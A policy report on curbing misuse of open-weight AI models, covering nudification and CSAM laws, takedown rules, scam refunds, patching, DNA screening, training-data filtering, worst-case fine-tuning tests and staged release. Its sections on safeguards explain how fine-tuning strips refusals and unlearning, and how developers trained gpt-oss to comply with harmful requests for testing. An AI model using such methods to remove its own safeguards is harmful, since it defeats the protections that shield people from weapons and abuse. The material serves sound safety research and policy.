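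National authorities and the EU's AI Office can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

The law is less clear about files of weights. Alexandersson (2026) explains in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, published on a Swedish digital-rights site, that the Act's exemptions for open-source systems don't apply to prohibited ones. Someone who adapts a general model into a finished undressing tool may therefore break the law even if they give it away. But the ban, like the marking duty, concerns AI *systems*, and Alexandersson doubts that it covers distributing bare weights in the same way. A Space that undresses people looks much more like a system than a LoRA does. The Commission has published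 draft guidelines on how the ban applies, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

It is also uncertain how far the ban reaches private users. Stanciuc and Alexandersson both say it covers them, but the Act generally exempts individuals from users' duties when they act for purely personal purposes. Even if the ban covers people who run models at home, it does not make the authorities more likely to find them.

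On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still online, according to research for the Green group in the European Parliament. The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to have closed. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the group who has been a target of deepfakes, told NewsIreland.EU, "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras." One afternoon is too short to judge a law, and regulators had not announced any fines. Still, the apparent closure of a site subject to an EU country's law would fit with operators responding to the chance of punishment rather than the size of the maximum fine.

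The Commission has begun with companies it can reach, asking Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they had done to stop undressing apps from spreading. It made these requests for information under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which also lets it fine companies for violations. The ten sites received about six million visits from the EU in October. If most of those visitors arrived through a search engine, removing the sites from its results could reduce traffic without anyone finding the operators, although people who already know the addresses could still visit.

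### British offences and American immunity

The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a CSAM generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. The bill defines a generator as something, including electronic information, that is made or adapted for creating such images. The definition should therefore cover a LoRA trained for that purpose, but not a general image model that an offender misuses.

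An uploader can commit this offence even if nobody ever uses the file, and so can a person who only keeps a copy. Police who seize a computer could charge its owner without proving which images he made. Website operators have a defence if they didn't know about the file and removed it promptly once they found out. No conviction for supplying a generator seems to have been publicly reported yet.

The British government is also legislating against undressing tools and plans guidance on making internet providers block websites that refuse to follow its rules, according to Digital Watch. Blocking could affect operators beyond the reach of the courts, although users can get round it with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country.

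In the United States, a host's main protection is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It blocks most civil lawsuits and state prosecutions, but not federal prosecutions.

A host would probably be immune if a victim sued over model weights that a user uploaded, because the file seems to count as information from someone else. The victim could argue that the file is a dangerous product rather than speech. That argument has helped some plaintiffs who sued over how a platform designed its own service, but a model host didn't design the uploaded model. No American court seems to have decided the question or held a host liable for what someone did with a downloaded model.

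The immunity is weaker for a company that runs the model. The operator of an undressing site produces the picture, so he can't easily claim that it came from someone else. Spaces fall in between, because a user wrote the app and a visitor supplied the photograph, but the host provides the service that runs it. Federal prosecutors could also charge a host that knowingly helped to distribute illegal images, though it would be hard to prove what the host knew about one file among three million.

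### What a liable host would delete

Suppose a country made hosts pay for every unlawful model they offered, whether or not they knew about it. A host would then do best to delete a file when

r × F > v

where r is the chance that the file is unlawful, F is the fine the host expects to pay if it keeps an unlawful file, and v is what the host gains from keeping the file. If one uncensored variant in 100 is unlawful and the expected fine is $2,000, keeping a variant costs the host $20 on average. A host that earns $5 from each would delete them all, including the 99 lawful ones. Security researchers would lose those models, and the host wouldn't share their loss.

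A host could check each file instead, but this is cheap only when the file's name or tag is enough to judge it by. Reviewing three million models at $5 each would cost $15 million, which Nvidia could afford but a volunteer site could not. Strict liability might therefore leave the market to one or two large companies and to sites that no court can reach.

If a host becomes liable for a file only after someone reports it, the host can leave other files alone but has no excuse for ignoring a report. However, people can download the file before the host acts. If a LoRA depicts a named woman, she or a friend may recognise her and report it quickly. A model that helps with weapons has no victim to report it until someone has used it, so a host would have to test for that danger itself.

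Misuse of the largest models could also be limited through the companies that rent out the hardware these models need or run them for customers. Like the distributors, these companies are few and easy to find. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), on terrorists' misuse of AI, argues that safety obligations should extend along the supply chain to the companies that run the models. These companies could refuse to run known uncensored variants, or watch for requests about pathogens. Neither measure would affect a smaller model run on a laptop, and a customer who rents only the hardware may be able to hide what they run on it.

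## Can harm be stopped where it is published, paid for or carried out?

An offender who runs a model privately usually still needs other people's services or systems to do harm with its output. A picture spreads through a social network, stolen money passes through a bank, an intruder needs a computer with a security flaw, and someone building a biological weapon may have to order DNA. The companies involved can block the act without knowing who the offender is or which model they used.

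Stopping harm where it is published, paid for or carried out is deterrence by denial. How well it works depends on whether offenders can avoid the company involved, whether that company has a reason to act, and how much its precautions burden everyone else.

### Forty-eight hours to remove a picture

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a sexual image of an identifiable person without their consent. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real picture. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. Threatening to publish a fake is also a crime, but the Act doesn't cover making one and keeping it.

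Prosecutors still have to find the publisher. The other half of the Act avoids that problem by placing a duty on websites and apps where the public posts content. Since 19 May 2026, these services have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to remove any "known identical copies". The request must be signed and include the image's location and a statement that the person did not consent. Email services and internet providers are exempt.

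The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. In May it reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of what the law requires. A week later it warned 12 operators of undressing apps that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request the removal of images. Each violation can cost up to $53,088, so a platform that ignored 100 valid requests could owe $5.3 million. The agency also wanted companies to number each request so that victims could track it, The Record reported. Victims who get no response within 48 hours can complain on a dedicated website, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

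The FTC does not seem to have announced a fine under the Act yet. The Justice Department went further in June, seizing websites that showed fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The warnings to undressing apps may achieve less than they seem to, because the removal duty concerns images that a platform has published. An app that sends the picture to its customer without publishing it has little to remove.

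### The British approach

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 focuses more on prevention. Companies must assess the risks on their services and take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering illegal content, including sexual images shared without consent. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice that describe ways to comply, but companies may use other methods.

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law in April, adds a 48-hour limit similar to the American one. It also makes it a crime to ignore certain Ofcom orders about intimate images, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). The UK government set the maximum penalty for platforms as a share of revenue, which matters more to a large company than a fixed sum.

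| | United States (Take It Down Act) | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Making a fake sexual image of an adult and keeping it | Not an offence | An offence |
| Removal after a report | Within 48 hours, since May 2026 | Within 48 hours, under an Act passed in April 2026 |
| Looking for other copies | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies | Ofcom's code recommends matching uploads against a database |
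| Maximum penalty for a platform | $53,088 per violation | 10% of worldwide revenue, or blocking in the UK |

Ofcom began checking compliance in September. By late October it had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into two unnamed pornography sites, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services were adopting the recommended matching system, while several others had blocked visitors from the UK instead. Blocking protects British viewers more than British victims, because people in other countries can still see the pictures.

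### Matching known images

Ofcom's recommended system uses a perceptual hash, a short code calculated from a picture's visible pattern. In a simple version, a program shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid and records a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for each darker one, which gives a 64-bit code. Compressing or slightly recolouring the picture changes only a few bits, so the system treats two pictures as the same if their codes differ in, say, ten bits or fewer.

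StopNCII.org, a service for adults, lets people calculate the code on their own device without uploading the picture. Ofcom notes that the code works for AI-generated fakes as well as photographs. Platforms that use the database can then block the picture before anyone sees it there. The American removal duty does not require this, but the FTC encourages companies to share codes with StopNCII and, for images of minors, with NCMEC.

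The more differences a system allows, the more often it blocks the wrong picture. If the bits were random, two unrelated 64-bit codes would differ in ten places or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons. But a platform compares every upload with its whole database, so with a million codes on file, about one innocent upload in 100 would match. Allowing only five differences reduces this to about one in two million, but lets more altered copies through. Real systems generally use longer codes, and the bits of real pictures aren't random, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off.

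Image matching misses a newly generated image because nobody has put its code in the database. Someone with an open-weight model can make another fake of the same woman in a minute, and she would have to find and report that one too. In *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), Ofcom cites evidence that matching is effective at detecting images shared without consent, and expects wider use to reduce how many people see them. This is plausible for a photograph that a former partner keeps reposting, but an offender who can keep generating substitutes loses much less when a platform blocks one.

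Finding new images requires a classifier, a program trained to recognise a type of content. In November, the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that Ofcom now recommends that certain services use classifiers to look for CSAM that nobody has identified before (*Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). This should catch some newly generated CSAM. It helps less with images of adults, because a classifier can recognise nudity but can't tell whether the woman consented, and neither can a watermark detector.

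### Wrongful removal and private copies

Because StopNCII keeps pictures private, a code may come from a picture that only the submitter has seen. Someone could submit the code of a lawful photograph, such as a rival performer's publicity shot, to get it taken down. The UK government's *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice* therefore distinguishes verified hashes, which are codes for images that someone has already determined to show abuse, from unverified ones. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) says that platforms will probably need more human reviewers when they use unverified hashes or loose matching. Ofcom also asks platforms to consider how a mistake could harm the user, who may lose an account or income.

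The American law gives platforms less reason to be careful about what they remove. A platform can be penalized for refusing a valid request, but the Act protects it if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. Even if only one doubtful request in 100 is valid, refusing a doubtful request carries an expected penalty of about $530, far more than the platform earns from most pictures. The Act also gives the person who posted the picture no procedure for getting it restored. A politician might use a false request to remove an embarrassing but lawful photograph, at least until the platform reconsidered.

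Offenders who want an audience can't easily avoid mainstream services. A boy who wants his school to see a fake nude has to send it somewhere his classmates look. But he can use private messages, and the British draft code's definition of the content that platforms should match depends partly on whether it is public. A picture can also go round a school in an afternoon, well within 48 hours. Somebody has to notice it first, too, and survivors interviewed for STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* described having to search the internet for pictures of themselves.

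None of this affects a man who makes images at home and shows them to nobody, since he uploads nothing for a platform to check.

### Making banks share the loss

In an authorised payment scam, victims make the transfer themselves because they believe they are paying a builder, a lover or the tax office. Banks used to refuse many refunds because the customer had approved the payment. Scammers often receive the money through money mules, people who lend out their bank accounts because they have been paid or tricked.

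Since 7 October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to refund scam victims up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five working days. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless that customer was vulnerable to the scam.

The rule gives banks a financial reason to intervene. Suppose a £2,000 payment has a 3% chance of being a scam. Before the rule, a bank that refused refunds lost nothing by sending it. Now a scam costs each bank about £1,000, so each loses £30 on average on such a payment. If phoning the customer costs £8 and stops half of the scams, the call saves the sending bank an average of £15. The receiving bank, which used to have no customer complaining to it, now has a reason to find and close mule accounts.

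Banks returned £112 million in the first nine months, or 88% of the money lost in the cases the rule covers, according to the regulator's early figures. These refunds do not show that scammers are stealing less. Losses from all authorised payment scams, including those outside the rule, were about £460 million in 2023 and £451 million in 2024, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association. In the first half of 2025 they were £257.5 million, 12% more than a year earlier, although the number of cases fell by about 8%.

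Banks may have become better at stopping small scams while larger ones continued. The figures can't show what would have happened without the rule. Many large banks had already been refunding victims under a voluntary code since 2019, so the rule was a smaller change for them. Still, the fall in cases doesn't support the fear that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless.

The rule does not cover card payments, cryptocurrency, transfers abroad or payments to an account that the victim controls, so a swindler can also take the money by one of these routes. He might persuade the victim to open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, move the savings there and send him the coins. Each extra step gives the victim another chance to become suspicious, so the rule may deter some scams despite this gap.

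Many scams start on social networks, which pay nothing under the British rule. EU negotiators provisionally agreed in November 2025 that platforms that knowingly leave fraudulent content online should compensate banks. This would give platforms, which see the scam before any money moves, a reason to act.

Payment controls also harm some honest customers. British banks can hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual, which could make someone miss the deadline for a house purchase. A bank may also decide that the cheapest precaution is to close the accounts of people whose payments look odd, such as a migrant who receives money from many relatives.

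### Fixing flaws before attackers use them

Once a machine has the patch that corrects a software flaw, attacks on it through that flaw fail no matter who launches them. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware spread through machines that still lacked the patch and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and health trusts in England.

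Releasing a patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old software with the new to find the flaw. Required or recommended patching times have to be judged against how quickly attackers can then exploit it. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to patch half of the flaws on a US government list of flaws already being exploited. The security company Mandiant found that attackers took an average of five days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2023. GLM-5.3-Flash has since built an attack on Chrome from a known bug with eight hours of computing.

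If the same fraction of the remaining machines is patched each day, the share still vulnerable after t days is

0.5^(t/h)

where h is the number of days it takes to patch half of them.

| Time to patch half of the machines | Still vulnerable after 8 hours | Still vulnerable after 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 99.6% | 94% |
| 5 days | 95% | 50% |
| 1 day | 79% | 3% |

Patching half of the machines within a day would have defeated most attacks at the 2023 pace. If an attacker needs only eight hours, patching at that rate leaves nearly four in five machines exposed when the attack is ready. Automatic updates can speed up patching for browsers and phones. Hospital scanners and factory controllers are harder to patch quickly because their owners may have to stop work to update them, and some manufacturers no longer issue patches.

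Defenders can avoid the race by finding flaws before attackers know about them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, held in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws. The average task cost about $152. The models available to both attackers and defenders have improved greatly since then.

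The maker of a program has two advantages in this search. It can examine the original source code, which attackers often lack, and it can search before releasing the program. But it has to find and fix nearly every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. It also can't install patches on most of its customers' machines. As AI makes flaws easier to find, the wait for customers to install patches will probably account for more of the delay in fixing them.

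Intruders do not always need a software flaw. They can get into a fully patched computer with a stolen password or a message that persuades an employee to let them in. Verizon's 2025 report found that about 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. Defenders therefore have to combine faster patching with other obstacles, such as requiring a physical security key to log in and keeping backups that ransomware can't reach.

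The owner of a computer system has a stronger reason to protect it than a platform has to remove a picture, because a breach can shut down the owner's business. But customers whose records leak bear much of the loss, and the company that wrote the faulty software may bear none. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to put more responsibility on such companies by requiring makers of connected products to handle flaws and supply security updates throughout a product's support period.

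Faster updates can cause damage too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and forced hospitals to postpone operations. A hospital that tests each update first avoids that risk, but it stays open to attack while it tests.

### Checking who orders DNA

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A customer submits the sequence of chemical letters, and the company ships the finished molecule. Biologists use this DNA to make vaccines, enzymes and crops.

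Before filling an order, a careful company compares the sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and checks the customer. If the sequence matches something dangerous, an employee checks whether the buyer works at a real laboratory and has a legitimate reason to want it. This screening works the same way whether the buyer got advice from a private model, a textbook or a colleague, and it happens before anyone gets hurt.

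Companies have little commercial reason to screen well. Screening costs money, delays orders and can annoy good customers, and a cheaper competitor may skip it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have promised to screen, and the group has said that they hold about 80% of the market. An attacker can look for a company among the other 20%, so his chance of meeting a check can be lower than 80%. Screening therefore achieves much less if most companies do it than if all of them do.

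The law has not made screening universal. A 2024 US framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not cover private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would legally require the companies themselves to screen. The European Commission proposed a similar requirement in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve the act. The UK issued voluntary guidance for companies in October 2024.

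Tests have found gaps in companies' existing screening. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had shipped test orders that should have raised concern. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI design tools could alter harmful proteins so that some screening programs no longer recognised them. The team made none of the proteins, so it couldn't be sure which would still be harmful. It warned the programs' developers before publishing, and the updated programs caught on average about 97% of the altered versions judged most likely to work.

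Like a software patch, that repair protects only the companies that install it. Checking the customer is a useful second barrier because it doesn't depend on recognising the sequence. A person with no laboratory or employer would have to explain himself even if the software found nothing wrong.

Some attackers could avoid the companies that sell synthetic DNA. Desktop machines let a laboratory make short pieces of DNA for itself, so their manufacturers would have to build screening into the machines. Someone might also steal a pathogen or find one in nature. Screening DNA does nothing about chemical weapons. The nearest equivalent for those is a seller who questions an unusual order for ingredients.

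Most buyers would hardly notice a screening law, because few orders resemble anything dangerous. It would mainly burden legitimate pathogen researchers, especially those at small or new laboratories that a company can't easily verify. Some firms also worry that a screening service will learn their trade secrets. SecureDNA, a non-profit foundation, offers free screening that keeps the sequence encrypted, so companies have much less excuse not to screen. Delaying a legitimate virologist by a few days is worth it if the check stops one order that could have contributed to an epidemic.

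## What can developers do before they release the weights?

Banks, platforms and DNA suppliers can stop an offender only when he needs something from them. A developer can act earlier, while it still holds the only copy of the model. Upstream controls are measures that a developer takes, or that others impose on it, before release.

These controls affect even people nobody can identify, because everyone downloads the same weights. If the model never acquired a capability in training, every copy lacks it. An offender using a private machine may have almost no chance of being punished, but the missing capability still makes his attempt harder or less likely to succeed. Other pre-release controls don't change the model but help the developer decide whether to publish it.

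### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A language model learns facts from its training text, so a developer can try to remove any text that contains dangerous ones. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on text about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter first searched each training document for technical terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the worrying topics. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in. A small classifier then checked whether each of the rest was about those topics or only shared some of their vocabulary. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

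For the main phase of training, the team removed every document that the word search had flagged, 8.4% of the total, without using the classifier. For a shorter final phase on higher-quality text, the team again removed every flagged document (9.4%) for one version of the model. For another version, it used the classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless, and removed only 5.0%. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

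O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a multiple-choice quiz on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original quiz, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a stricter version, in which models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

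Researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the science that had been left out of their training data. They used fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights in steps, one for each batch of text. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant science.

That is impressive for a safeguard, but 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the amount used in the original training. The run took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think good text would be harder to get than computing power. The data and tests they used had cost their makers more than $200,000, and material on real weapons should be harder to assemble. Nobody knows how much of that material an attacker would need. Someone who can pick out the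 right papers also needs the model less.

Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well on an open-book test of 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a passage containing the answer. Filtering could also fail when a model searches the web. The model may add little for someone who can find and read the passage himself, but it could still explain what he doesn't understand. Newer models are also much better at working with documents than the small ones tested.

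Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of certain topics. Models treated this way did badly on those topics even when they were given text containing the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood attacks that used both further training and supplied text.

### Does filtering work in larger models?

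Anthropic reported in 2025 that filtering training data had reduced harmful abilities in its own experiments and left useful ones intact. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single words and phrases instead of whole documents. If a news story about a war contains one sentence on a disease, for example, their filter hides that sentence and keeps the rest of the story.

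One study tested data filtering on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. When only the medical parts of documents were filtered out, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Filtering out whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

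The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, which is encouraging because the models that matter most are far larger than any in these experiments. Filtered models' resistance to retraining looks less likely to hold at that scale. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the largest filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text as a model that had undergone "unlearning", a treatment meant to suppress knowledge after training. But Rathi and Radford also found that larger filtered models needed less text to catch up, relative to their original training.

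OpenAI's less promising result suggests that partial filtering achieves little. When it trained gpt-oss, OpenAI used about half the usual amount of data from several biology-related datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount and found no substantial difference in biology performance. A fact that appears in 40 documents still appears in about 20 after halving, and a large model may need only a few to learn it. The result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, where the team tried to remove nearly everything on the topic.

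### Why added safeguards come off

Filtering means retraining the model from scratch, so developers would much prefer a safeguard they could add to a finished model. Researchers began proposing such methods in 2023. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues published one of the best known, designed to make safeguards survive further training by an attacker. They hoped that removing the safeguards would take almost as much work as training a new model.

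The early results did not hold up. By the end of 2024, Qi and colleagues had shown that the usual tests could make safeguards look more durable than they were. Researchers test a defence against a limited number of attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works and can keep trying in private. Tse and colleagues report that other researchers undid leading unlearning methods with as few as ten training examples unrelated to the forbidden topic.

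This is probably because training applied afterwards hides knowledge without erasing it, so a little more training brings it back. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the harmful knowledge. A hospital that adapts a model to its own notes could therefore remove a safeguard by accident.

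In July 2026, Anthropic described a possible middle course, in which the developer confines selected abilities to separate modules during training and leaves those modules out of the public release. The developer could keep the full version on its own servers for vetted biologists. Tse and colleagues report that this has worked only at small scale so far.

### Testing the worst version of a model

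Before deciding whether to release a model, a developer can fine-tune it for harm, as an attacker might, and measure what it can then do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in 2025. If users can remove refusals, testing only whether the model refuses would teach a developer little about what people will be able to do with it.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests. It then refused almost none of them and kept its other abilities. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

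OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help beginners create a known biological threat. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the others. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model of the time.

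The hacking version hardly improved. It could not complete any of five simulated network intrusions without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the competition problems set for professionals. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably be noticed. These figures are already out of date. A year later, GLM-5.3 turned a known Chrome bug into a working attack in about one attempt in eight.

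OpenAI published the weights after its internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions fell short of the High capability threshold, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

The comparison with o3 understates the risk added by a downloadable model of equal ability, because OpenAI could watch how people used o3 and close accounts. The team also did not try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. But it gave rival open models no comparable training, which exaggerated gpt-oss's advance over them.

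Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent ones. The sixth asked for clear criteria for the High level, and OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally but did not disclose them. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had one passage removed from the review before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

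Other developers have also fine-tuned their models to comply with harmful requests before releasing them. Thinking Machines, an American company, did this before it released its Inkling models in 2026, and had four outside organisations test Inkling in other ways. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the altered versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than what people could already download.

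Any such result can go out of date, because the weights stay in circulation while fine-tuning methods improve. A model that was safely below a threshold in August 2025 might not be today.

### Testing for CSAM ability without making any

In the United States and several other countries, nobody can lawfully run this kind of worst-case test for CSAM, because trying to generate such images is illegal whatever the purpose, even if the attempt fails. So if a model host suspects that an uploaded LoRA (a small add-on file that specialises an image generator) can produce CSAM, it can't lawfully check by trying to generate an image.

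Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, found a way to avoid this problem. An image generator turns random noise into a picture over many steps. Their method, Gaussian probing, attaches the LoRA to the generator and runs it on noise without a prompt. It records the activity in the middle of the network at each step and never converts the result into an image. Averaging over many noise samples gives a profile of how the LoRA has changed the generator. A classifier then compares this profile with those of LoRAs whose purpose is known. Authorised organisations gave the team lawful access to real CSAM LoRAs for this comparison.

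The method identified LoRAs made for CSAM with 100% accuracy, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. But a perfect score on a limited sample doesn't rule out errors. If a test included 100 such files and the method caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. False alarms also matter because Civitai's users have trained hundreds of thousands of LoRAs in a single month. At that volume, wrongly flagging one in 1,000 would mean reviewing hundreds of innocent files a month.

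*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, avoids both illegal images and illegal training files. The researchers extracted the main direction in which each LoRA pushes the generator, without running the generator. They trained a classifier on 300 LoRAs made from artificial faces to tell children, youths and adults apart. It scored 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But LoRAs that draw children are usually innocent, such as those made to illustrate picture books, so this method could narrow down which files need a closer look but can't show that a file is meant for abuse.

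Both methods would help hosts more than the developers of general image models. Suriyakumar and colleagues test only whether someone trained a LoRA directly on abusive material, not whether a harmful ability appears when a user combines several LoRAs or merges models. Hosts also cannot examine a LoRA that an offender never uploads.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also open access gradually. Thinking Machines describes a path that begins with a few users on the developer's servers, widens to monitored public access and may end with publishing the weights. In between, customers can fine-tune the model on the company's machines without receiving the weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company similarly offered a preview of its smaller model, Inkling-Small, and held back the weights until it had finished testing.

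Developers can offer a model as a hosted service before they release its weights. During that time, the provider keeps logs and can close accounts, so the threat of being caught still has some deterrent effect. The delay also gives defenders time to prepare, which is most useful in cybersecurity. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, but a delay that short helps only organisations that patch quickly. Even if Z.ai's security partners had found every relevant flaw on the first day and software makers had released fixes immediately, about 84% of affected machines would still have been vulnerable when the weights came out, assuming it takes 55 days to patch half of them, the pace that Verizon reported. If patching half took five days, about 14% would have been vulnerable.

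Delaying a model's release does almost nothing to prevent sexual images, because nobody can use the extra time to protect people's photographs from misuse. For biological weapons, a delay could give legislatures time to close gaps in DNA screening, but they take years to act.

Developers can also restrict downloads to recipients they have approved, such as university laboratories. This keeps much of the benefit for research, but every recipient has to keep the files secure, because a single leak ends the restriction for good. It therefore works much better with a few dozen recipients than with 10,000.

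Thinking Machines says its release stages need not end in publication, but it has not said what evidence would make it stop. Without a stopping rule, staging may only delay the release.

### When should a developer hold a model back?

Concordia AI and Z.ai tried to supply such a rule in a framework published in November 2026. In it, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A green-zone model poses a broadly acceptable risk even after someone has removed its safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights. A yellow-zone model poses a risk that is tolerable only with precautions, so the developer should stage or restrict the release. A red-zone model has crossed a "red line", meaning that it could lead to an unacceptable outcome, such as serious help with a biological attack, so the developer should suspend the release and reassess.

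To place a model in a zone, developers weigh what it can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Under the framework, they should judge ability by what a well-resourced attacker could extract through fine-tuning. The framework's standard is stricter for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because an ability that would be acceptable in a model the provider monitors may be too dangerous to publish. Developers should retest after any major change to the model and check whether small increases in risk over successive releases have added up to a large one.

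The framework's protective measures differ greatly in what they do once an offender has a private copy.

| Stage | Measure | Effect on a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Filter dangerous text from the training data | Lasts until someone retrains the model or supplies the text |
| After training | Train safeguards to resist tampering | Current methods fail after a little more training |
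| After training | Add a separate program that screens requests and answers | None once the user switches it off |
| At release | Open access in stages | None after the weights are public |
| After release | Trace altered copies and watch those on public sites | None |

These thresholds contain no numbers. Tse and colleagues call for a "holistic judgment", so two careful developers could put GLM-5.3 in different zones. The developer that wants to publish the model also makes that judgment. The framework covers only general-purpose models near the frontier, not the small image generators used to make most synthetic CSAM.

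The UK AI Security Institute rates two measures among the most important: filtering training data to reduce the risk, and full-access audits to measure it. In a full-access audit, outside testers get the weights and can modify the model. In its much narrower review of gpt-oss, METR examined OpenAI's plans and transcripts but did not fine-tune the model. The institute published its ratings in August 2025 and calls them the best guesses of its technical staff. It had also just helped to produce *Deep Ignorance*, so its high rating isn't independent evidence for filtering.

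### Skills that no filter can separate

Filtering training data seems to work for biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific findings, and a model can't easily deduce the result of an experiment that is missing from its data. Thinking Machines makes this argument but concedes that a capable enough model might work out some of what was removed.

Hacking is different because finding a flaw in a program requires understanding the program, which a programmer also needs to do to fix it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can remove offensive skills while leaving defensive ones. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it described the model's cyber capabilities as "emergent", which suggests that they came with its general skill at coding. A developer that filtered out everything useful to an intruder might end up with a model that few programmers wanted.

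Filtering is probably even less effective against fraud. A scam message is ordinary persuasive writing with a false claim in it, and writing one doesn't depend on knowledge from any particular set of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can suppress precise knowledge but not general tendencies, such as using toxic language, that don't depend on knowing any particular fact.

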